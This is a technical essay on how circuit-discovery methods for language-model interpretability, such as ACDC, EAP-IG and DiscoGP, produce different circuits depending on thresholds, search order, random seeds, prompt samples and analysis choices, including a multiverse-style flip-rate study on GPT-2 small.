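Every discovery method needs a rule for when to stop removing edges, and that rule mostly determines how many edges the circuit has. When several edges could serve the same function, the search order or random seed can determine which ones remain.

### Three ways to set the size

ACDC compares the effect of each removal with a threshold $\tau$. Let $H$ be the graph that remains at some point in the search, $H'$ the same graph without the edge under test, and $D$ the KL divergence from the full model's predictions. ACDC removes the edge if

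$$D(H') - D(H) < \tau.$$

Each test starts from the current graph, so small amounts of damage can add up. After $n$ removals, the total divergence can be as much as $n\tau$. Bayat Makou and colleagues found one circuit in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model by removing 77,137 edges at a threshold of 0.000251, which allows a total of about 19. They measured a divergence of only 0.285, so a typical removal did far less damage than the threshold permits. Researchers therefore can't predict how faithful the final circuit will be from the threshold alone.

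EAP keeps the $k$ edges with the highest scores, so $k$ sets the circuit's size directly. Raising $k$ from 200 to 300 adds 100 edges and removes none. But EAP scores each edge separately, and a high-scoring edge is useless if the circuit lacks the edges that bring it information. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept as many of EAP-IG's top-ranked edges as ACDC had kept. In the four larger of their five Pythia models, the EAP-IG circuits recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC. In the larger models, EAP-IG needed three to five times as many edges to reach half of the full model's accuracy.

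Mask learning puts a price on edges. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* mostly uses a method called DiscoGP, which gives each edge $e$ a trainable number $l_e$. At each training step, DiscoGP adds random noise to $l_e$ and keeps the edge if the result is positive, which happens with probability $\sigma(l_e) = 1/(1+e^{-l_e})$. Its objective includes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fidelity}} + \frac{\lambda}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} \sigma(l_e),$$

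where the fidelity loss measures how badly the circuit does the task and $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model. The sum is the expected number of edges kept, so $\lambda/|E|$ is the price of one edge. Training makes an edge more likely to stay if keeping it lowers the fidelity loss by more than this price. With $\lambda = 1$, the price is about 0.00003 in GPT-2 small, and about 2.5 times lower in a model with 80,581 edges. The same weight can therefore be strict in one model and lenient in another. DiscoGP also has a term that pushes the rest of the model towards failing the task.

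### Size as a point on a curve

All of these settings trade size against faithfulness. Conmy and colleagues studied this trade-off on a task where a small model completes "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". They varied ACDC's threshold, the sparsity weight in Subnetwork Probing and the number of components that Head Importance Scoring keeps, then plotted each circuit's KL divergence against its number of edges. With zeros as the replacement value, ACDC found all the best circuits with more than about 20 edges, but not all the best smaller ones. Which method looks best can therefore depend on circuit size.

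Varying the sparsity weight can also skip some circuit sizes. Suppose the best circuits with 100, 200 and 300 edges have fidelity losses of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. With a weight of 0.0019 per edge, the 300-edge circuit has the lowest total loss (fidelity loss plus the sparsity penalty), at 0.67. With a weight of 0.0021, the 100-edge circuit has the lowest, at 0.71. No weight makes the 200-edge circuit optimal, so a small increase in the weight can shrink the optimal circuit from 300 edges to 100. Bhaskar and colleagues avoid this by setting a target sparsity and letting training adjust the penalty to reach it.

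The threshold doesn't matter much when every edge is either essential or useless. This is roughly the case in the compiled Tracr models, where Conmy and colleagues used zero ablation and recovered the correct circuits at every positive threshold they used. Trained models don't seem to have such a clear gap between essential and useless edges.

### A threshold sweep in five models

Bayat Makou and colleagues had no reference circuit for their word-copying task, so they chose thresholds by circuit size and faithfulness. For each Pythia model, they ran ACDC at 11 thresholds from 0.01 down to 0.000001, each about 2.5 times smaller than the last. They discarded a threshold if another gave both a smaller circuit and a lower divergence. They then looked for circuits that kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy, had a divergence below 0.5 and fell within the size range expected for that model.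 A person picked one of the remaining thresholds.

| Pythia model | Edges in model | Chosen threshold | Edges in circuit | Edges at next lower threshold | Edges at next higher threshold | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 1,324 | 0.00158 | 436 | 590 | 295 | 0.238 |
| 160M | 11,467 | 0.000631 | 1,396 | 2,138 | 904 | 0.284 |
| 410M | 80,581 | 0.000251 | 3,444 | 5,949 | 2,073 | 0.285 |
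| 1B | 10,009 | 0.00158 | 939 | 1,425 | 551 | 0.485 |
| 1.4B | 80,581 | 0.000631 | 2,097 | 3,770 | 1,197 | 0.499 |

Moving the threshold by one step changes the size of the circuit by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8, and moving it by two steps changes the size by a factor of two to three. The size does not level off over any range of thresholds in the table. We would expect it to level off if the edges fell into two clear groups.

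These differences in size limit how much the circuits can overlap. In the largest model, the overlap between the circuits at the chosen threshold and the next lower threshold can't exceed $2{,}097/3{,}770 = 0.56$, even if the larger circuit contains every edge of the smaller. Two researchers whose methods differed only by one step in $\tau$ would report quite different circuits.

The selection criteria are reasonable, but they leave a lot to judgement. The largest model's circuit has a divergence of 0.499, just inside the limit of 0.5. A limit of 0.45 would have excluded it and probably led to the 3,770-edge circuit instead. The criteria also include an expected size range, so the size of the final circuit partly reflects that assumption.

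However, the paper's main conclusion didn't depend on the exact threshold. Bayat Makou and colleagues took circuits found with a natural mix of common and rare words and tested them on words from particular frequency ranges. Accuracy on these words, as a share of accuracy on the original mix, changed by at most 5.5 percentage points between neighbouring thresholds. This kind of check takes a lot of compute; the sweeps used about 289 of the project's 736 GPU-hours.

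Researchers also build circuits from learned features, which are patterns of activity inside components. They use cut-offs to prune the resulting attribution graphs too. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider it an open question whether feature-level circuits vary as much as circuits made of heads and MLPs.

### Which copy survives

The two-copy model, which outputs "$A$ or $B$", shows why search order matters. Suppose inputs of 0 and 1 are equally common, ACDC replaces removed nodes with 0, and we measure damage as the share of inputs the circuit gets wrong.

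If ACDC tests $A$ first, it removes $A$ permanently, because $B$ still works and the output doesn't change. It then keeps $B$, because removing both would make the output wrong whenever the input is 1. ACDC therefore keeps whichever copy it tests last if the threshold is below 0.5, and removes both if the threshold is above 0.5.

Changing the threshold can also swap one copy for the other. Suppose $B$ fails to copy a 1 in 4% of cases, so removing $A$ makes 2% of all outputs wrong, and ACDC tests $A$ first. At a threshold of 0.01, ACDC keeps $A$ and removes $B$, and at 0.05 it does the reverse. The two circuits are the same size but have nothing in common, so raising ACDC's threshold doesn't always give a smaller version of the same circuit.

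Gradient methods can miss both copies. They need a smooth version of "or", such as $Y = A + B - AB$, whose gradient with respect to $A$ is $1 - B$. On a clean run with an input of 1, $B$ is 1, so this gradient is zero. The gradient with respect to $B$ is zero for the same reason, so EAP gives both copies a score of zero. EAP-IG averages the gradient as both nodes rise from 0 to 1, which gives each a score of about 0.5. It keeps both if $k$ is large enough, but has to break a tie if there is room for only one.

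In mask learning, the random starting values decide. Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities of keeping $A$ and $B$, and $c$ the price of a node. When the input is 1, the circuit fails only if both copies are missing, so the objective is

$$(1-a)(1-b) + c(a+b).$$

Gradient descent increases $a$ at a rate of $1-b-c$ and $b$ at a rate of $1-a-c$. If $a$ starts slightly larger than $b$, it increases faster and the gap grows. Once $a$ is close to 1, keeping $B$ has almost no benefit but still incurs the penalty $c$, so $b$ falls to zero.

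### Shuffling the heads in a layer

In real models, the heads within a layer run in parallel and are numbered arbitrarily, so they have no natural order. Conmy and colleagues tested the heads from the highest number to the lowest. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes ACDC runs on the IOI task in GPT-2 small that differ only in the order of the heads within each layer. Every run worked backwards from the last layer and used a threshold of 0.00398.

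| Replacement value | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every run | Edges in at least one run | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted activation | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.75% |
| Zero | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.50% |

With corrupted activations, about half the edges in an average circuit appear in every run. The other half, about 179 edges, come from a pool of 434 that appear in some runs but not others. So the order of the heads, which has no meaning in the model, determines about half the circuit.

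Search order matters even more when ACDC zeroes edges. Only 14% of an average circuit appears in every run, although larger circuits should overlap more by chance. Adding runs tends to reduce the number of edges common to all of them, so this comparison assumes a similar number of runs for both replacement values. A plausible explanation is that zeroing an edge also deletes constant information, which many edges may be able to supply. ACDC could then cut whichever of these edges it tests early, but would have to keep more of those it tests later.

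### Random seeds in mask learning

Mask learning has no search order, but its results depend on the random seed, even when the loss stays the same. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports 20 IOI runs of DiscoGP on GPT-2 small that differ only in their seeds. DiscoGP looks for circuits that can do the task with every other edge set to zero. All 20 circuits were at least 99.7% accurate.

| Number of runs | Edges in every run so far | Edges in at least one run so far |
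|---|---|---|
| 1 | 897 | 897 |
| 2 | 292 | 1,576 |
| 5 | 64 | 3,089 |
| 10 | 32 | 4,752 |
| 20 | 20 | 6,560 |

The first two circuits have an overlap of 0.185, so they share a little under a third of their edges. On nine benchmark tasks, the overlap between a pair of runs ranged from 0.185 to 0.264. IOI circuits of this size would have an overlap of about 0.015 by chance.

The seed affects which edges are chosen, but training clearly favours some edges over others. Twenty random circuits of the same average size would cover about 15,000 edges between them, and almost certainly no edge would appear in all 20. The real circuits cover fewer than half as many edges. But the total was still growing after 20 runs, and a single run would have found only about a seventh of the edges that appeared in at least one run.

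Circuits found with the same sparsity weight can also differ in size. The 20 circuits, all found with the same settings, ranged from 805 to 1,132 edges.

### Means, medians and gradient estimates

Researchers using EAP or EAP-IG have to combine each edge's scores from many prompts into one number. Adding the scores gives the same ranking as taking the mean, but the median can give a very different one. Suppose one edge scores 10 on one prompt and 0 on four others, while a second edge scores 1 on all five. The first edge has the higher mean (2 against 1) but the lower median (0 against 1). An edge can rank high by the mean because of large effects on a few prompts, but to rank high by the median it has to matter on most of them. Either choice could be right, depending on whether the circuit should also explain the unusual prompts.

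Méloux and colleagues varied the aggregation method, the replacement value and the gradient estimation method. The table compares some pairs of the resulting circuits. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which a circuit gives a different answer from the full model. The number of shared edges is calculated from the circuits' sizes and overlap.

| Model and task | Settings compared | Edges | Circuit error | Shared edges | Overlap |
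|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | EAP-IG with sum and averages; EAP-IG with median and corrupted activations | 28; 10 | 0.19; 0.20 | 3 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | EAP-IG with median; gradients at the two endpoints with sum | 6; 9 | 0.69; 0.69 | 1 | 0.071 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | EAP-IG with sum; EAP-IG with median | 20; 20 | 0.11; 0.11 | 20 | 1.000 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | EAP-IG between prompts; EAP-IG between internal activations | 20; 5 | 0.11; 0.10 | 1 | 0.042 |
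| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | EAP-IG between prompts; gradients at the two endpoints | 7; 448 | 0.65; 0.59 | 7 | 0.016 |

The overlap of 0.086 comes from changing both the aggregation method and the replacement value, but aggregation accounts for most of the difference between the circuits. The 16-edge circuit that EAP-IG found with the sum and corrupted activations lies inside the 28-edge one. The 10-edge circuit shares only three edges with the 28-edge circuit, so it shares at most three with the 16-edge one. Changing only the aggregation method therefore gives an overlap of at most $3/23$, or 0.13.

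The overlap of 0.071 is weaker evidence of a problem. Both circuits disagree with the full model on 69% of prompts, so neither explains the behaviour well and there is little reason to expect them to match. The comparison also changes both the aggregation method and the gradient estimate.

The results for GPT-2 small are more informative because the circuits have low error. Switching from the sum to the median made no difference on IOI, but interpolating between internal activations instead of prompts gave a five-edge circuit that shared only one edge with the original 20-edge circuit. The overlap could have reached 0.25 if the original circuit had contained all five edges, so the difference in size explains only part of the low overlap.

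The lowest overlap in the table, 0.016, is due entirely to the difference in circuit size. The 448-edge circuit contains every edge of the seven-edge circuit, so the low overlap doesn't mean that the methods found unrelated mechanisms. Reporting the share of the smaller circuit's edges that also appear in the larger one would make this clear.

### Small changes near a cut-off

Méloux and colleagues point out that the selection step can turn small changes in scores into large differences between circuits. With a cut-off of 0.0100, an edge with a score of 0.0101 is in the circuit and one with 0.0099 is out, although their effects are almost the same. If a fraction $f$ of a circuit's edges swap places with edges outside it, the overlap between the old and new circuits is

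$$J = \frac{1-f}{1+f}.$$

Suppose 60 edges in a 200-edge circuit score within 2% above the cut-off, and another 60 edges score within 2% below it. Changing these scores by up to 5% could replace the first 60 edges with the second 60. The old and new circuits would still share the 140 strongest edges, but their overlap would be 0.54 (140 of 260 distinct edges).

ACDC can magnify a small change further because each removal alters the graph in which it tests the next edge. In the two-copy model with an imperfect $B$, raising the threshold from just below 0.02 to just above it makes ACDC replace $A$ with $B$. In real runs, rounding errors may reverse a close decision. Bayat Makou and colleagues sometimes got slightly different circuits when they reran ACDC with the same random seed.

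## How much does the circuit change when the prompts are resampled or reworded?

A new sample of prompts for the same task can change a large part of the circuit. When Méloux and colleagues resampled their prompts, the resulting EAP-IG circuits had average overlaps between 0.33 and 0.69, apart from one trivial case with a single edge. Rewording the prompts gave higher overlaps, between 0.64 and 0.89.

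### Circuit discovery as estimation

Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as statistical estimation, like using a poll to estimate how a country will vote. They divide the process into four stages.

1. **The effect on one prompt.** Let $M_e(x)$ be the activation that edge $e$ carries on prompt $x$, and $Y(x, m)$ the metric when the model runs on $x$ but the edge carries $m$. For a clean prompt $x$ and a corrupted prompt $x'$, the effect of the edge is
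$$S_e(x, x') = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x)).$$
2. **The average effect** over the whole distribution $D$ of prompt pairs that the researcher cares about:
$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim D}\,[S_e(x,x')].$$
3. **The estimate** from a sample of $n$ pairs:
$$\hat\mu_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_e(x_i, x'_i).$$
4. **The selection rule** $\mathcal{A}$, which turns the estimates for all edges into a circuit, given settings $\Lambda$ such as the number of edges to keep:
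$$C = \mathcal{A}\big(\{\hat\mu_e\}, \Lambda\big).$$

Patching the same edge on the same prompt pair always gives the same effect. Sampling error enters at the third stage, because the effect differs between prompts. If its standard deviation across prompts is $\sigma_e$, the estimated mean effect over $n$ prompts has a standard error of $\sigma_e/\sqrt{n}$.

Suppose an edge has an average effect of 0.0102 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and the cut-off for including it in the circuit is 0.0100. With 100 prompts the standard error is 0.0005, so in about a third of samples the estimate falls below the cut-off and the edge drops out. With 10,000 prompts the standard error is 0.00005, and the edge almost always stays in.

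### How much of the variation is real?

Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of every edge on individual prompts. This is so slow that they did it only for GPT-2 small on IOI and Greater-Than. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With EAP's gradient estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

Edges therefore really matter more on some prompts than on others, and gradient estimates make the relative variation about twice as large. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, EAP would need about four times as many to reach the same relative precision.

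More prompts would not make EAP accurate, however. Its error on each prompt pair is the difference between a straight-line approximation of an edge's effect and the true effect, and these errors may not average out to zero. With enough prompts, EAP's ranking of edges becomes stable, but it could still be wrong.

### Resampled, new and reworded prompts

Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap, a standard way of estimating sampling error, to see how this variation affects whole circuits. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original with replacement, so each new dataset repeated some prompts and left out others (about 37% on average). They then reran the entire search on each dataset. In separate tests, they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts.

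The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The three tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement, in which the model has to choose a singular or plural verb to match a noun. The table gives the average overlap between pairs of circuits, with the circuit error in brackets.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 (0.11) | 0.88 (0.03) | 0.89 (0.01) |
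| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.86 (0.15) | 0.88 (0.16) |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 (0.69) | 0.76 (0.22) | 0.74 (0.18) |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 (0.21) | 0.74 (0.24) | 0.64 (0.22) |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 (0.21) | 0.51 (0.18) | 0.85 (0.17) |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 (0.08) | 1.00 (0.06) | – |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 (0.80) | 0.80 (0.77) | – |
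| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 (0.75) | 0.77 (0.74) | – |

GPT-2's perfect overlap on the agreement task isn't informative, because the circuit has only one edge. In the two Llama models, the agreement circuits overlap by more than 0.65 in every test but differ from the full model on about three-quarters of prompts, so a circuit can be fairly stable and still be a bad explanation.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are less stable in larger models. The IOI results fit this, but circuit size could explain part of the difference in stability. With one common configuration of EAP-IG, the IOI circuit had 20 edges in GPT-2 and only seven in each Llama model. Swapping one edge lowers the overlap to 0.90 for a 20-edge circuit and to 0.75 for a seven-edge one. Swapping three of seven edges lowers it to 0.40, which is about the average overlap for Llama-3.2-1B.

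Some pairs of circuits also overlap far more than others, which the averages don't show. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the overlaps have a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.33. In GPT-2, the overlaps sometimes form separate clusters. This could mean that the search switches between a few distinct circuits, or only that a few edges are close to the cut-off.

The overlap averaged 0.56 with the bootstrap, 0.79 with new datasets and 0.80 with paraphrases across models and tasks. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts' meaning and wording than to sampling noise, but I would not put much weight on that comparison.

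The bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing new datasets, so the first two figures should be similar, but they differ. The circuit errors also differ. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the error is 0.66 with the bootstrap and 0.15 with new datasets. Resampling alone should not quadruple the error, so the original datasets or the circuit sizes probably differed between the tests.

### Changing only the names

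*All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports a narrower test, applying EAP to sets of IOI prompts that differed only in the names they contained. The resulting circuits differed, and their overlap fell as the number of edges $k$ increased. If the edges had been chosen at random, overlap would have risen with $k$.

A likely reason is that scores are closer together further down the ranking, so a larger circuit has more edges near the cut-off.

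A shared IOI mechanism could rely on some edges more for "Mary" than for "Alice", because names affect the model's activations even though they don't affect how a person would solve the task. The paper's argument that the circuit should not depend on the names if IOI had a unique mechanism is therefore too strict. The falling overlap suggests that much of the disagreement between circuits is among weak edges, which is compatible with a stable core.

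### Do single prompts use the same components?

Li and Subramani measured consistency by finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task. Each circuit $C_i$ contained the 10% of components with the highest scores on prompt $i$. The task's consensus circuit $S_P$ contained every component that appeared in at least a share $P$ of these circuits. Their measure of consistency is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that the consensus circuit covers:

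$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

How much the circuit changes depends heavily on what counts as a component. In models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, the median reuse of whole heads and MLPs at $P = 50\%$ was 88.6% with EAP-IG and 78.4% with relevance patching, another gradient-based method. For individual MLP neurons, it was only 3.9% and 4.5%, respectively.

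Different prompts can reuse many of the same heads and MLPs without all using the same task-specific mechanism. With EAP-IG, the consensus circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so many components recur regardless of the task. In the two Gemma 2 models, more than 93% of the components in these circuits were MLPs. The same MLP can also contribute to two different computations through different neurons.

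The few neurons that recur seem to matter. On average, removing a task's consensus neurons lowered accuracy on that task by 29.4 percentage points more than removing another task's neurons did. For whole heads and MLPs, the difference was only 0.7 points.

### Families of prompts

Circuits can differ systematically between prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found that IOI prompts fall into families with different circuits.

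Their method, ACC++, traces a circuit from one run on one prompt and needs no corrupted prompt. It relies on the fact that a head's attention score from word $d$ to word $s$ is

$$x_d^{\top}\,\Omega\,x_s,$$

where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual streams at the two words and $\Omega$ is a matrix built from the head's weights. ACC++ splits $\Omega$ into separate directions and calculates how much each earlier component contributes along each one. It removes the largest contributions until the head stops attending to $s$, and records those contributions as edges. It then repeats the process for the heads that supplied them.

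Franco and colleagues traced circuits for prompts in both name orders (ABBA and BABA) and 15 different wordings, then grouped the circuits by overlap. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly by name order, with no clear grouping by wording. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller groups that followed the wording.

Both of GPT-2's groups include the name mover head 9.9, but it receives different information in each. On the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 uses that mark. On ABBA prompts, the correct name comes first, so the mark would point to the wrong person, and head 9.9 instead uses more general cues about repetition and structure.

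These descriptions of the signals are tentative, because a language model wrote them and only 63% of GPT-2's signals passed a test for having a meaningful description. The grouping doesn't depend on the descriptions. It counts two circuits as different if they use the same edge but different directions, so it can separate prompts that an ordinary edge-level comparison would put together.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran a more direct test in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. For each model, they found a circuit containing 5% of the edges on one name order and measured its faithfulness on the other.

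| Model and method | ABBA circuit on ABBA | ABBA circuit on BABA | BABA circuit on ABBA | BABA circuit on BABA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, real patching | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| GPT-2 small, EAP-IG | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, EAP-IG | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, EAP-IG | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

With real patching in GPT-2, the BABA circuit works on both orders, but the ABBA circuit recovers only about half the behaviour on BABA prompts. This would make sense if BABA prompts rely on most of the same parts of the model as ABBA prompts, plus some others. In the Llama model, each circuit does about equally well on both orders, so there is little sign of separate families.

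Rai and colleagues extended the test to 136 pairs of prompt variants, covering four tasks and three models. They counted a circuit as failing on the other variant if it scored clearly below that variant's own circuit. Both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. By this rule, Llama's ABBA circuit fails on BABA prompts because it scores 0.85 and the BABA circuit scores 0.99, even though the ABBA circuit does no worse on BABA prompts than on its own. Some of the 86 one-way results may therefore occur because one circuit is weaker on both variants.

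The seven two-way failures are better evidence of different mechanisms, but not all of them are convincing. One pair involves prompts that list objects in eight boxes and ask what is in a particular box. The circuit for the eighth box scored 0.96 on questions about the third. This counted as a failure because the third box's own circuit scored 1.08, even though 0.96 is closer to the full model's score of 1. The clearest case is in IOI, where replacing names with labels such as "Person X" caused failures in both directions in all three models.

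Overlap is much less informative than these transfer tests. The median overlap was 0.45 for the seven pairs and about 0.55 for the others. Two circuits found from separate halves of the same variant's prompts had an overlap of 0.58, so the circuits for most pairs of variants share edges almost as much as two circuits for the same variant do.

### Does averaging over more prompts help?

More prompts reduce sampling error, but they can't separate families that the researcher has mixed together. If a share $p$ of the prompts belongs to family A and the rest to family B, the average effect of an edge is

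$$\mu_e = p\,\mu_e^{A} + (1-p)\,\mu_e^{B}.$$

An edge with an effect of 10 in prompt family A and 0 in family B averages 5 in an equal mixture, so it will probably stay in the circuit. If family A makes up only 5% of the prompts, the edge averages 0.5 and ranks below an edge with an effect of 1 on every prompt. Sampling more prompts in the same proportions makes these averages more precise but doesn't change how much each family counts toward them.

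Rai and colleagues demonstrated the problem by mixing two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in one of them.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
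| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's circuit is nearly useless or worse on the other task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. About 98% of its edges appear in at least one of the single-task circuits, so it is largely a combination of the two. Someone who saw only its high faithfulness would have no reason to suspect it contained two mechanisms.

A circuit found on a mixture of two tasks doesn't always perform both. When Rai and colleagues used EAP instead of EAP-IG on the same mixture, the circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. In a mixture of IOI and a sequence-copying task in GPT-2, IOI had to make up 40% of the prompts before the mixed circuit performed IOI as well as a dedicated IOI circuit did.

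Pooling ABBA and BABA prompts can also make edges look essential. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* identifies three edges that seemed essential for IOI. Removing them from circuits that DiscoGP had already found cut average accuracy to 52.3%, close to guessing. In a separate test, DiscoGP searched without the three edges and found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. But when it searched on ABBA and BABA prompts separately, it found accurate circuits without those edges. The paper takes this as evidence that the edges are not indispensable. However, the circuits may have succeeded because the separate tasks are easier. On ABBA prompts the answer is always the first name, so a circuit could copy that name without checking which name repeats. Testing each circuit on the other name order would show whether it relies on such a shortcut.

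Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their individual edge scores before averaging, then finding a circuit for each group. The grouping separated names from letter labels perfectly in all three models. It roughly separated ABBA from BABA prompts in GPT-2 but put them together in the two larger models, which fits the transfer results. The researchers had to supply the number of groups, because their automatic rule typically chose ten when there were two or three variants. Outside the seven pairs with two-way failures, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups of prompts.

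## What happens when all the choices vary together?

Mahale varied seven kinds of choice at once for one model and one task, and found that two specifications picked at random led to different descriptions of the model 73% of the time. Much of that disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. When the circuits are of equal size, the descriptions differ about 27% of the time, but that is an average over all sizes, including the smallest circuits, which barely do the task, and the largest, which all get the same description.

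### Running every defensible analysis

The method comes from psychology. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) proposed running every reasonable combination of analytic choices and reporting all the results. Its example was a published study that linked women's religiosity to their fertility and relationship status. That study's researchers had to decide which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile, whether someone who is dating counts as single, and whom to exclude. Five such choices gave 120 usable combinations for the study's first experiment, and only seven produced a statistically significant effect.

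The number of combinations grows quickly because the options for each decision multiply. In *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) give an example in which four decisions with 3, 2, 3 and 2 options produce 36 analyses. They also separate two standards for including an analysis. An analysis is defensible if a reviewer would accept it as the only one in a paper. Defensible analyses are equivalent if they also measure the same thing, so that the choice between them is arbitrary. For instance, psychologists can score a task by the share of correct answers or by a measure that corrects for a bias towards one answer. Both scores are defensible, but they aren't equivalent because they measure different things.

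Many choices in circuit discovery are defensible but not equivalent. For example, logit difference and answer probability are both standard metrics, but only answer probability rises when a component promotes both names.

### Five choices on Greater-Than

Méloux and colleagues ran a smaller experiment of this kind on GPT-2 small and the Greater-Than task. They varied the resampling, the aggregation, the replacement value, the gradient estimate and the pruning together, and compared 125 of the resulting circuits. No method consistently gave circuits that resembled each other.

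However, the circuits drew on a small pool of edges. Across a larger set of 330 circuits, only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared. The published frequencies imply an average of at least 56 edges per circuit, and 330 random circuits of that size would include about 14,000 different edges. So the searches strongly favour certain edges, although the selection from among them varies between searches. About half of the 464 edges appeared in at least 10% of circuits, and 94 appeared in at least 30%.

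Very few edges appear in nearly all circuits. The paper reports that seven appear in more than 80% of them, but its table lists only four above that level. Seven of the ten most common edges run from an MLP to another MLP or to the output.

### Mahale's grid

Mahale's August 2026 study is much larger and starts from a legal question. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation on how a system reaches its decisions, and a circuit could serve as evidence. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file the same statement if they studied the same model with the same software but chose different defensible settings.

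Using GPT-2 small and the IOI task, Mahale varied seven kinds of choice, including the metric, the ablation and corruption, and the random seed. Mahale committed the analysis plan to a public repository before the main run, which makes it harder to drop inconvenient specifications afterwards.

The software was AutoCircuit, a library for finding and testing circuits. According to its *Mask gradient* documentation, a researcher builds a discovery objective by choosing a quantity, such as logits, probabilities or log-probabilities, and whether to summarise it as the right answer's value, its lead over the wrong answer, or a mean squared error. The library then ranks edges by the absolute size of the gradient. With logits and one particular starting point, this method is exactly EAP.

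The grid had 15,840 specifications, of which 7,561 produced a circuit and a statement about it. Fixed code, rather than a human or language model, wrote each statement, so the same circuit always got the same wording. The statement included the circuit's location in the model, such as the early or late layers, and its size class.

### The flip rate

Mahale's main measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs of specifications that produce different statements. If $N$ specifications produce a statement and $n_c$ of them produce statement $c$, then

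$$F = 1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)} \approx 1 - \sum_c \pi_c^2, \qquad \pi_c = \frac{n_c}{N}.$$

The fraction inside the first sum is the chance that two randomly chosen specifications both produce statement $c$. $F$ is 0 if all specifications produce the same statement and 0.5 if they split evenly between two statements.

The flip rate was 73.2%, about what 3.7 equally common statements would produce. The most common statement came from 41.1% of specifications. The two most common statements differed on more than details, since one placed the circuit in the early layers and the other placed it in the late layers.

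The 95% confidence interval for the flip rate, 72.5% to 73.8%, is narrow because the grid is large, but it doesn't cover uncertainty about which specifications belong in the grid. Mahale points out that the grid lacks optimal ablation, which AutoCircuit doesn't offer, and calls the flip rate a lower bound for that reason. But adding optimal ablation would lower the rate if it mostly led to the most common statement.

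### Fixing one choice

Fixing the metric lowers the flip rate more than fixing any of the other six choices, but only to 59.4%. A standard that specified only the metric would therefore remove less than a fifth of the disagreement.

The metric affects the statements most, while the combination of ablation and corruption affects circuit size most, even though size is part of the statement. This is probably because the replacement value determines how much damage removing each edge does, and so how many edges have to stay. The metric determines which edges score highest, which can change the circuit's location as well as its size.

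Suppose changing the ablation alters the size class in 40% of cases and the location in 5%, while changing the metric alters each of them in 30% of cases. If changes in size class and location are independent, the ablation alters the statement in $1 - 0.6 \times 0.95 = 43\%$ of cases and the metric in $1 - 0.7 \times 0.7 = 51\%$. The metric therefore changes more statements, even though the ablation changes the size class more often.

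### How much of the disagreement is about size?

A threshold rule determined each circuit's size, and the sizes range from 10 to 10,000 edges. The flip rate is 27.5% among pairs of circuits with the same size. It is 27.1% when the analysis also removes size from the statement, which is still above the limit that Mahale set in advance.

Only about a fifth of all pairs have the same size. For the overall rate to reach 73.2%, about 85% of the remaining pairs must have different statements. Mahale reports the flip rate at each size, along with the rate for random circuits with the same number of edges:

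| Edges in circuit | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

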